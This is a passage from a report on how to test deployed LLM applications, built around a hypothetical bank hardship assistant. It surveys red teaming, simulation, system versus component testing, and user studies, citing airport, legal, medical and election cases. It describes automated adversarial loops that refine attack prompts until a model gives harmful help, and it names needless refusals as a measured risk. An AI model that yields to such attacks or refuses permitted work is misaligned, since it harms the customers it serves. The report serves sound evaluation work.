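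Zhang and colleagues' loop found more failures than replaying its fixed starting cases did, on every model and agent for which they had a baseline. They stress that their figures measure how often the loop discovers failures. If 30% of its attempts succeed, the bank learns that a persistent attacker can do damage, but learns very little about how many customers will have a bad experience.

Adversarial testing depends heavily on the judge, because if it mistakes harmless replies for failures, the attacking model will learn to produce more of them. Zhang and colleagues found that different pairings of attacker and judge produced different evidence. When other models reviewed the verdicts, they mostly agreed on pass or fail but less often on the reasons and the risk scores. A person should therefore check any serious failures the judge reports before developers start fixing them.

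### Looking for rare cases without attacking

Many failures happen when nobody is trying to trick the assistant. It may go wrong because a customer writes half in Polish, has lost one of two jobs, or is asking on behalf of a parent. In simulation testing, people think up situations like these and a program writes many conversations around them. IMDA counts this as a benign form of red teaming. The AI Verify Foundation counted it separately in its pilot, recording simulation in ten projects and adversarial red teaming in seven.

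Simulation and red teaming should be kept apart because their results measure different things. In a guest article in the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI proposes measuring simulation by the number of critical failures per several thousand runs, and red teaming by the time it takes to get past the defences. The simulation figure isn't the failure rate customers will see, since simulation deliberately includes more odd cases than ordinary traffic does.

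Singapore's Changi Airport used both kinds of test on AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions about things like check-in, transit and shops. The two testing firms worked quite differently, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025).

| | PRISM Eval | Guardrails AI |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Automated attack that refined its prompts in the light of replies | Simulated conversations with ordinary and unusual travellers |
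| Risks | Six kinds of harmful content, including disinformation, hate and illegal activity | Invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals |
| Volume | About 27,000 prompts | About 100 conversations of several turns for each topic |
| Scoring | An LLM judge, from −2 (complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful help), with 3 or more counting as a failure | One automated judge per risk, adjusted over three or four rounds to match the airport's criteria |

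PRISM Eval's testing took about 50 hours of its own staff's time and 50 of the airport's, plus roughly a week for the chatbot's developer to connect the two systems. It deliberately left out factual accuracy, so AskMax could have done well on all 27,000 prompts and still sent travellers to the wrong terminal, the kind of mistake Guardrails AI was looking for. PRISM Eval's tool was also designed mainly for bare models, and the case study recommends adding techniques suited to a complete chatbot with filters.

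The simulation was also limited because Guardrails AI generated the conversations before replaying them to the chatbot, so they could presumably drift away from its actual replies, as any fixed script can. But the airport did change its priorities partway through, after seeing patterns in the early results. Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025) quotes Joe Chiu, a vice president at the airport's operator, as saying that the simulation helped identify "previously overlooked or under tested cases". This is a customer's endorsement on a seller's website. Changi is a good example of how to divide the work, but the case study gives no failure rates for either test, so it offers little evidence of how much each method found.

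Testers can also explore a system without attacking it. In late 2024, 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries to look for cultural stereotypes in four language models. The organisers told them to write as ordinary users would. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) reports 1,335 replies that annotators accepted as biased, 86.1% of them obtained with a single message. IMDA concluded that such bias is "not uncommon in everyday use" and can appear without an attack.

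The 86.1% figure needs careful interpretation. Participants earned three points for succeeding in one message but only one point for succeeding in three, which encouraged them to succeed in fewer messages. Some of their questions also forced the model to choose between two groups. Because nobody acted as an attacker, the exercise did not measure how much more bias an attack would have produced.

### A medical example

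In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on difficult medical cases. Three clinicians prepared 1,500 scenarios in nine categories, including clinical accuracy, privacy and ethics, and the team drew 690 at random. A scenario could include deliberate complications, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or changed patient demographics. Each model answered all 690, and GPT-5 scored the replies on seven dimensions. Human reviewers checked 760 replies, about 10% of the total, including replies to every high-risk scenario.

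| Model | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had the third-highest mean score of the eleven models but failed at least one scenario completely, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo never scored below 0.53. Feier and colleagues conclude that a model's worst result is a better guide to patient safety than its average. The worst result is worth reporting, but it can depend on a single reply, and another run might well change it.

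The reviewers' corrections may be more useful to other testers. Most concerned suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions, where GPT-5 tended to overrate sympathetic replies that left out a necessary safety step. A judge of the bank's assistant could also overrate a kind message that never offers to open a hardship case. On fairness questions, changing the patient's demographic details raised errors by 10% to 20%.

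In this report's terms, the study used a static suite with adversarial content, although Feier and colleagues call it red teaming. The scenarios were fixed, and no tester reacted to a reply. Most of the systems tested were models rather than deployed products, and the team queried each in isolation, so the scores don't show how a hospital's own application would behave with its filters and documents in place. GPT-5 also graded its own answers, and all nine authors work for one company, John Snow Labs. The study is best read as an example of how to construct hard cases and check an automated judge.

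### Turning a find into a permanent test

The two approaches are closest after an adversarial campaign ends, when its findings can become fixed tests. Zhou recommends exploring the application freely first, then turning what was found into regression tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says every later release must pass such tests. IMDA planned something similar for the Singapore challenge, and rewarded short exchanges partly because they are easier to turn into a benchmark.

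Suppose a tester at the bank gets the assistant to promise a pause at the end of a 14-message conversation. The tester removes messages one at a time until the failure stops, which might show that only four matter. Those four become the test case, recorded with the assistant's version, the date and a pass rule. The tester adds a few reworded variants, so that developers can't pass the test by blocking one phrase, and a similar but legitimate request that the assistant should still answer.

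An attack that works only sometimes needs more repeats than the five in the golden case. If it succeeded in three runs out of ten, an unrepaired assistant would still pass five runs in a row about 17% of the time and ten in a row about 3% of the time.

After this, anyone can run the case, including people who could never have found the failure themselves. A skilled tester's afternoon of work can add cases to the fixed suite that the people who wrote it didn't imagine, and the bank can compare the results between versions and show them to an inspector. This answers much of the complaint that adversarial testing produces only anecdotes.

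Storing successful attacks in a fixed suite doesn't remove the need for new adversarial testing. Those attacks worked on an earlier version of the assistant, and the next version may resist those exact messages but fail on others that a tester would find within an hour. Fixed suites also need a supply of new failures, while adversarial testers can work without a suite. IMDA suggests red teaming as an alternative for organisations that can't afford to build a benchmark.

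### What a campaign can miss

Critics say that the results depend too much on who does the testing. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) agrees and adds that repeating the exercise need not widen coverage if the organisers choose the team in the same way. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) concedes that red teaming "lacks a systematic methodology". Supporters can fairly reply that a golden set also depends on its authors' skill, only less visibly. A second team can check every failure in the report if the log is good, without the talent needed to find them. Changing the mix of testers between campaigns and running an automated loop alongside them both help to widen coverage.

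Nobody knows, though, what share of the failures a campaign has found. A list of risk categories with the number of attempts on each shows where the testers looked, which is useful but doesn't answer the question. A rough estimate is possible if two teams work separately. Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches, and software inspectors have borrowed the method:

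estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both.

If one team finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and three failures are common to both, the estimated total is 100, and the bank has seen 32 of them. If 12 are common to both, the estimate is 25, and the bank has seen 23. The formula assumes that all failures are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the obvious ones, which makes the estimate too low, especially if the teams have similar backgrounds. The estimate is therefore more useful for showing that many failures remain than for showing that few do.

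A campaign that finds nothing is the hardest result to interpret, because the assistant may be sound or the testers may have been weak or short of time. PRISM Eval reports the average number of steps it needs to produce a bad reply, which accounts for effort, but the AI Verify Foundation notes that no accepted threshold exists for calling a public chatbot "sufficiently robust". The average is more useful for comparing versions. If the same tool needed five steps in March and 40 in June, the assistant has probably become harder to break, at least for that tool.

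A bank can also check its testers by secretly planting faults in a copy of the assistant, such as a weakened filter or last year's policy. If the testers miss these faults, their clean report on the real assistant is weak evidence that it has none.

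## Testing the whole application or the model alone

A tester can run a fixed suite or an adversarial campaign on the bank's finished assistant or on the model alone, and the results can differ a lot. The model alone doesn't have the bank's hardship policy, so it would fail most of the golden set. It also has no filters, so it may produce text that the finished assistant would never show a customer.

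The AI Verify Foundation gives context and complexity as reasons for testing the whole application. Context determines how much error is tolerable and which errors matter. A hospital will tolerate fewer invented facts in a clinical application than in a staff helpdesk, so IMDA rejects a single baseline for all applications. The Foundation also points out that a wrong number of polyps can make a summary of a colonoscopy report useless, yet a standard quality score may give every fact in a medical summary equal weight.

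Even a familiar measure such as "faithfulness" can mean different things. Some scores count the statements that the source documents support, while others count those that the documents don't contradict. If the assistant tells a customer that a payment pause won't affect their credit record, and the bank's policy never mentions credit records, the reply would fail on the first kind of score but pass on the second. Someone who knows the bank's business has to choose which kind to use.

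Complexity matters because every part that the bank adds to the model can fail. Some parts can also repair the model's failures.

### How errors build up and how a filter can remove them

Suppose retrieval finds the right policy passages for 95% of questions. Given those passages, the model writes a correct answer 95% of the time, and the output filter lets through 98% of correct answers. If a customer gets a correct answer only when all three steps work, the success rate is

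0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.88.

Every part scores at least 95%, but the application as a whole gives only about 88% of customers a correct answer. The bank's real figure might be slightly higher, since the model will sometimes answer correctly from the wrong passages. Even a model that never made a mistake when given the right passages would only raise the rate to 93%. Errors accumulate with each step, so an application with ten steps that each work 98% of the time succeeds about 82% of the time.

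The filter can also make the product safer than its model. Out of 1,000 questions, retrieval and the model together produce about 98 wrong answers. Suppose 20 of those promise a payment pause and the filter catches 18 of them, leaving two.

| Outcome per 1,000 questions | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sees a correct answer | 902 | 884 |
| Filter blocks a correct answer | 0 | 18 |
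| Customer sees a false promise of a pause | 20 | 2 |
| Filter blocks a false promise | 0 | 18 |
| Customer sees another wrong answer | 78 | 78 |

A test of the unfiltered replies would find ten times as many false promises as customers see. It would also not show that the filter blocks 18 correct answers. The bank would probably accept that loss, because staff can help a customer who gets no answer, whereas a false promise may lead to a missed payment. But the bank can only make this choice if it has tested the assistant with the filter running.

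AlgorithmWatch reports in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* that its research substantially improved the reliability of Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. This is AlgorithmWatch's own account of its influence, and the organisation had too little access to other chatbots to examine them in the same way.

### What 17 deployers chose to test

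The AI Verify Foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025 to learn how firms test whole applications. It matched 17 organisations that had deployed an LLM application with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States. The rules required testers to examine the application itself, not just its model.

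Sixteen of the applications were already live, seven of them as trial versions or with a limited group of users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and only five, including Changi Airport's chatbot, served outside users. In 12 cases a person was part of the workflow, so an error would not necessarily have reached a customer. The most common uses were summarising documents, answering questions from retrieved documents and extracting data. Only three applications used an LLM to direct an agent's steps, so the pilot offers less guidance on agents.

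Each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers examined a selection.

| Risk | Number of applications |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or unstable answers | 15 |
| Breach of rules specific to the use | 9 |
| Harmful or offensive content | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 |
| Unfair bias | 5 |
| Security | 3 |
| Disclosure of data | 3 |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 |

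Many of these risks took a form specific to one application. Standard Chartered, whose application drafts emails to wealthy clients, worried about breaking the rules on investment advice. Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities there. MIND Interview measured how outcomes from a tool that screens job candidates differed by sex, race and the two combined.

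This is why testers rarely used public benchmarks. Testers used them for risks that look much the same everywhere, such as toxic content, but no public benchmark can check answers that come from a company's internal documents. IMDA's list of recommended benchmarks likewise includes none for biased decisions or data leakage, because every organisation has its own definition of fairness and its own confidential information.

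Testers therefore had to find or create their own test data, and 13 of the 17 projects reported this as a major difficulty. Few deployers had enough historical data. Changi General Hospital had patient records, but experts had to annotate them before a program could use them for scoring. To test a road safety chatbot, the firm Verify AI used an LLM to write questions from the chatbot's source document. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the web version of the pilot's findings, describes test data as "very hard to get in a highly regulated industry like Financial Services". Logs from live use may help later if the application keeps enough detail and someone removes the personal information.

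Some of the pilot's counts are inconsistent. In the text, 14 testers used LLM judges and 13 used human reviewers, but the table has these numbers reversed. The count for fixed-rule checks is ten in the text and nine in the table. According to the summary, testers used application-specific data most often, but the chart shows nine projects with such data and ten with simulations. One bar in the same chart, with a count of five, is mislabelled and probably stands for public benchmarks.

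A more serious limitation is that the organisers did not ask to see the test results. The pilot is good evidence of what deployers worry about and what makes testing difficult, but it can't show how reliable the 17 applications were, or whether testing the whole application found faults that model tests would have missed. The preference for application tests doesn't show much either, since the rules required them.

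### Finding the part at fault

IMDA uses the term "output testing" for a system-level test that judges only the final reply. It recommends running the test with all filters and other safeguards in place, so that the result reflects what users will see. For the bank, this test gives the overall figure of 88% but doesn't explain what went wrong with the other 12%. The test also ends when the reply appears, so it can't show whether the customer then does the right thing.

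Component testing can provide the explanation. The bank's unit tests would supply the 95% for the search and the 98% for the filter in the calculation above. To get the model's 95%, the tester skips the search, puts the right passages into the prompt by hand and scores the answers.

Multiplying the results of separate tests can give the wrong overall success rate, though, because a question that is hard for one part may also be hard for another. Suppose the search fails on 5% of questions and the model, tested with the right passages, also fails on 5%. Then 95% of questions get through both steps if the failures fall on the same questions, but only 90% do if the failures never overlap. The bank has to run the parts together to find the actual rate.

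Faults can also arise between the parts, as Ma and colleagues point out, so good component scores are no substitute for an output test.

A tester can also switch off one part of the application and rerun the whole suite, which researchers call ablation. If the bank turns off retrieval and the share of correct answers falls from 88% to 10%, the assistant was relying on the policy documents. If the share only falls to 80%, most of the correct answers are coming from another source, perhaps a summary of the policy that a developer pasted into the system instructions. Customers would not notice the problem until the policy changed and the assistant kept quoting the old version.

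Switching off one part at a time can mislead when two parts do the same job. If the input filter and the output filter both stop requests for another customer's balance, turning off either one changes nothing, and a tester might conclude that neither matters. The tester also needs to run the test with both off. These tests require access to the application's internals, and four projects in the pilot reported that they couldn't trace their application's steps in enough detail.

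Changi General Hospital's application shows how testers can check intermediate steps. The application reads a patient's medical reports, extracts the key facts and recommends follow-up based on an established guideline. The obvious test is to have an LLM judge score how well the finished summary and recommendation match an expert's version. The testing firm Softserve added two checks. One compared the extracted facts with the correct facts. The other put the facts through the guideline's decision tree, a fixed series of questions that leads to a recommendation, and compared the result with the application's advice.

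A hypothetical example shows what these checks add. A guideline calls for another examination after three years if a patient has three or more polyps, and after five years otherwise. One patient's report lists four polyps.

| Extracted number of polyps | Recommended interval | What the two checks show |
|---|---|---|
| Four | Three years | No fault |
| Two | Five years | Wrong fact, guideline applied correctly |
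| Four | Five years | Right fact, guideline applied wrongly |
| Three | Three years | Wrong fact, correct advice by luck |

A judge that scores the whole summary might well miss the error in the last row, since the advice is correct and most of the text would be too. Softserve ran both checks with ordinary code, which reduced its dependence on the LLM judge. The AI Verify Foundation recommends this approach mainly for high-stakes uses because it takes more work. It also suits tasks with a definite rule to check against, and much of the bank's hardship policy would supply such rules.

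### Measuring finished legal research tools

The pilot produced no public error rates, but outsiders can measure a commercial product's error rates without the maker's help. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three research tools that lawyers were already paying for: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three retrieve legal documents before answering. LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free".

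The team, mostly from Stanford University, wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them before the test so that it couldn't choose questions to fit the results. Human reviewers read each answer and counted it as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. By this definition, the three tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

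The tools failed in different ways. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, either refusing or failing to cite proper support. This makes its overall hallucination rate look relatively low, but more than two in five of the answers it completed were hallucinated.

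Some errors show why retrieval doesn't solve the problem. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A search that matches on wording will easily find an old judgment on the right subject, much as the bank's search might return last year's six-month pause. Magesh and colleagues add that the rule that applies can vary between jurisdictions, and that some legal questions have no single document that settles them.

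All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which the team tested on the same questions without a legal database. So the additions to the model probably helped, though far less than the advertising suggested. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retrieval, because the products may also have differed from GPT-4 in their model and instructions. To measure that, the team would have needed to switch retrieval off, which the closed products didn't allow. The questions were also meant to expose weaknesses, so lawyers' everyday questions might produce fewer errors. The rates describe the tools in the first half of 2024 and shouldn't guide a purchase now, but the method works equally well on current versions.

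### The case for testing the model

Thousands of applications may use the same model. If the model readily gives instructions for making a weapon, or gives worse advice in Malay than in English, they all start with that problem. The model's developer can correct the fault for everyone through further training, whereas a bank using the model can only try to work around it. If 1,000 deployers each spent the 50 to 100 hours typical in the pilot, they would spend 50,000 to 100,000 hours in total, much of it finding the same faults. A small clinic might not have the expertise to find them.

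Ma and colleagues provide some support for centralising this work. They argue that behaviour becomes less predictable, and testing more expensive, as one moves from the ordinary code around the model to the model itself. The model, which deployers share, is therefore the hardest part for each of them to test.

A developer has to decide whether a model is safe to release before any bank has built a product on it, so at that point it can test only the model. A bank choosing between two models also wants to compare them before paying to build an assistant on each. IMDA notes that public benchmarks reduce the work of testing and give similar applications a common reference point, as long as the questions suit the use. Results from two banks' private test suites cannot be compared in this way, because each bank has its own documents, questions and pass rules.

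The model's own behaviour also matters when the parts around it fail. In the table above, the filter cuts false promises from 20 to two per 1,000 questions. If the filter stops responding and the code lets replies through unchecked, customers will see all 20. A bank that has tested only the complete assistant won't know how much the assistant depends on the filter.

These are good reasons for developers to test models thoroughly and for banks to read the results, but weaker reasons for a bank to rely on those results alone. No developer can test whether the assistant knows about the three-month limit, and, as Yu and colleagues found, the bank's own prompt can change how well the model performs. Whether a supervisor should accept a developer's results is a separate question.

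Some tests can be used on both the whole application and the model alone. In the pilot, the testing firm AIDX ran general content safety benchmarks on a health assistant and on a platform for searching company documents. If a bank sends the same questions to the bare model and to its assistant, the difference between the scores shows what the bank's own instructions, documents and filters contribute. The bank needs to use the same model version and settings in both tests, since a published score may come from a different set-up.

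### Which Claude did the election testers test?

A dispute before the 2026 US midterm elections shows why testers should record how they reached a model. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, presented results from the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Its contractor had put popular Google searches to seven AI services and collected more than 150,000 answers. In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

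In November, NPR reported that Anthropic had responded by saying some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. Programmers use this interface to build Claude into their own products, while ordinary voters use the Claude app or website. The nonprofit answered that it had found comparable results on the web.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines and polling places differ between states and even precincts, and change with each election. A model can't learn next month's arrangements from old training text, so the product needs a current source. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it would add official voting information to its chatbot from a database run by the nonprofit Democracy Works, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official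 US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). Tests that bypass such an addition, or ran before it, don't measure its effect.

Voters also mostly use the model through the app. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in a sampled week, about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, were about elections and voting. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that the share was more than 5% on Election Day and concludes that the company's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. That does not show what share of answers were correct, because an answer can link to an official website and still give the wrong deadline.

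The nonprofit's check on the web was the right response. If the error rates were similar, the safeguards either weren't working or didn't address these mistakes, so missing safeguards can't explain the poor result. But "comparable" needs a number, because if testers put 200 questions to each version and a third of the answers were wrong, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to nine percentage points. A better comparison would ask both versions the same questions on the same day and report how many answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

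Tests of election information have used both approaches. For Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, experts rated answers that five models gave through developer interfaces in early 2024, and judged about half of the answers inaccurate. States United used consumer products, including a free ChatGPT account. Developer interfaces make it much easier to send thousands of questions automatically, but consumer products are closer to what voters see.

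The bank's assistant, by contrast, reaches the model through the developer interface, so a good test result for the supplier's consumer app may depend on safeguards that the bank doesn't get. The bank should ask the supplier which safeguards come with the interface, then test the assistant with whatever the bank has added.

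## The case for testing with real users in realistic scenarios

An assistant can give a correct reply and still leave the customer worse off. Suppose it writes, "You may be able to pause payments for up to three months," and offers to open a case. This reply would pass every condition in the golden set. But the customer, tired and reading on a phone, takes it as a yes, closes the chat and skips the next payment. Nobody opened a case, so the bank records a missed payment.

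People who favour testing with real users argue that both harm and benefit depend on what a person does before and after the reply. Some customers leave out the fact the answer depends on, such as one who has lost their job but writes only "can I skip this month?" Others misread the reply, or trust it when they should have checked it. Testers can add a badly worded question to a fixed suite, but the suite can't show what the customer would have said next or done afterwards.

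A model's errors can mislead experts too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions made 736 pairs of decisions. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The paper concludes that the model's help made the physicians more accurate overall but also led some of them to rely on it when it was wrong.

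Satisfaction ratings can also miss failures. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 US college students reported on their own use of ChatGPT for two weeks. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet they failed to get what they wanted 23.1% of the time. Conversations of several turns failed 2.5 times as often as single exchanges, perhaps only because people keep typing when the first answer fails. The students chose which conversations to submit, so the rates may not be typical.

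### Six ways to include the user

Scenario tests range from a fixed script to an experiment on real customers. The table lists them from least to most realistic.

| Test | Who plays the customer | What the bank can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted conversation | Nobody; the messages are fixed | Whether a new version handles the same exchange as well as the old one |
| Simulated user | A language model with a goal the assistant can't see | Whether the assistant gets the right result when each message depends on its last reply |
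| Paid testers | People acting a part | How people word requests, misread replies and decide what to do |
| Shadow running | Real customers, served by staff as usual | How the assistant's unseen drafts compare with what staff did |
| Limited release | A small number of real customers | What happens when people act on the replies, with staff ready to step in |
| Randomised trial | Real customers, split by chance between the assistant and the usual service | Whether the assistant changes how things turn out |

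The later tests generally cost more, and the last two expose real customers to the assistant's mistakes. A bank would therefore run the cheaper tests first and fix the faults they find.

### Simulated customers with a hidden goal

The best-known example of a simulated user comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent can't see, so the agent has to ask what the customer wants. The agent also has company rules, a database and tools for changing it. The benchmark includes 115 retail tasks, such as returning an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking.

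*Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the agent is scored as successful only if the final database exactly matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain all the information the task required. A program checks the replies by searching for the expected text.

The bank could copy this design. The simulated customer might be told that they lost their job last week, want six months without payments, will settle for three, and should mention the job only if the assistant asks. At the end, a program checks that the database has exactly one new hardship case, on the right account, with lost income as the reason and no payment pause in force. This catches an assistant that talks well but never opens the case. The bank would run each task several times.

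Newer benchmarks extend the idea. In τ²-bench, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), the customer can act as well as talk. Its 114 telecom tasks resemble technical support calls in which both the customer and the agent have tools. *T1-Bench* (2026) has longer tasks that span several connected areas of business. In *τ^τ-Bench* (September 2026), an AI developer has to build a customer-service agent using a company's records and a client it can question. The developer's score depends on how well that agent serves simulated users on tasks the developer never saw.

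All of these depend on the simulated customer behaving like a real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators as users in τ-bench's 165 tasks, always with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

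The simulators were too easy to deal with. A simulator might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, where a person would write something like "Hi, I need help with a return". To compare habits, Zhou and colleagues use

similarity = 100 × 2 × (the lower rate) / (simulators' rate + people's rate),

which is 100 when the two rates are equal. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, a similarity of 48. It wrote short messages 1.0% of the time and people 29.0%, a similarity of only 7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. When the team described the differences in one simulator's prompt, some habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

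The people also disagreed with the automatic check. They judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones failures or partial successes. Neither verdict is enough alone, because a customer can't see that the agent changed the wrong record, and the check may reject a valid solution its author didn't foresee. The bank should therefore inspect the database and ask the tester what happened.

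Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for broad comparisons. They suggest then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the same agent performs best. Their participants were role-playing and came from one mostly English-speaking US population, so a bank elsewhere would need to recruit people more like its customers.

### NIST's pilot with three kinds of test

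NIST has tried fixed prompts, deliberate attacks and ordinary use on the same applications. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe the pilot, ARIA 0.1, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST invented three tasks, each standing in for a more serious risk:

- **TV Spoilers:** discuss a series without giving away the plot. This stands in for protecting private or dangerous information.
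- **Meal Planner:** suggest meals that fit the user's diet and preferences. This stands in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder:** help plan a trip. This stands in for stating false information with confidence.

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing: model testing to confirm claimed abilities, red teaming to put the application under stress, and field testing to examine how people use it normally. In model testing, NIST sent three fixed prompts for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. These prompts tested the application rather than the bare model, so this report classifies ARIA's model testing as a static system-level test.

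Red teamers tried to make the application release forbidden information or withhold permitted information, because NIST counted both as violations. Field testers got an everyday goal, such as planning a meal, and chatted until they felt they had what they needed. Both groups then filled in questionnaires. Trained annotators labelled conversations from all three levels.

NIST (2025) gives example scores from 0 to 10 for three applications. A higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable for its purpose.

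| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

A did worst under attack, B with ordinary users, and C on the fixed prompts. Someone who had seen only the fixed-prompt results would have worried too little about B and perhaps too much about C. NIST takes the highest (worst) of the three scores as the overall result, so good results at two levels can't offset a bad one at the third.

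In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) offer three explanations for C's results. Its users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts poorly, or the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. These explanations have very different consequences for a bank, because the first would mean that the field test was wrong, while the third would mean that the fixed test was wrong.

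Part of the pattern also comes from who did the scoring. Only annotators scored the fixed prompts, because there were no users to question. The annotators rated B as slightly riskier under attack (3.75) than in the field (3.58). B's high field score comes from the testers, who rated its risk at 5.00. The field testers rated A and C as less risky than the annotators did (1.67 against 3.06 for A, and 2.03 against 3.56 for C). A bank that runs a field test should therefore collect the users' opinions and also have an expert read the conversations.

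Greenberg and colleagues report that the pilot had only 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. They warn against ranking models because the scores don't yet account for uncertainty. NIST adds that comparing the three applications is not meaningful, since each had a different task. Comparisons between levels are also unreliable. For instance, the field-test scores for superfluous information were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for a travel planner, a TV guide and a meal planner, which is suspiciously similar for such different applications. The pilot shows that the three kinds of test can disagree, but it has too little data to show how often they do or which to trust.

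### Medical advice for the public

In a much larger study led from Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse people perform than the model they are using. They recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant had the symptoms. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors agreed on the right course of action, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

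The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, often the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating the patient.

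| | Models alone | People using the models | Simulated patients using the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | 57.3% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. A hospital that had tested only the models would have expected a large benefit.

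Information was lost at two points in the conversations. In a random sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left important details out of their first message, and only seven of those added more later. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but participants often left it out of their final answer. The models offered 2.21 conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and participants were not very good at picking the right one.

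Some of the fault lay with the models. Two people described symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Simulated patients would have understated the problem, because they did better than people. Their results also varied less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. For naming conditions, their scores had no relationship to people's scores on the same scenarios. A hospital that relied on simulated patients could therefore misjudge which cases need work, as well as how many patients will struggle.

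The study has limits. The participants were not ill, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. Participants used the models through a plain chat window, without the instructions and safeguards a finished medical product might have. All three models are old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

Newer work suggests that at least one cause remains. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) notes that test cases usually present the important facts already sorted, whereas in a real consultation someone has to draw them out. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, tested whether 11 models do this. Only 33.5% of replies asked for more information when that was the right step, even after the researchers had added brief instructions. Instead, the models often recommended care too early. This doesn't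 measure what people do with a newer model's advice, but it gives the bank a reason to check whether the assistant asks why when a customer asks to skip a payment.

### Real customers, with staff still in charge

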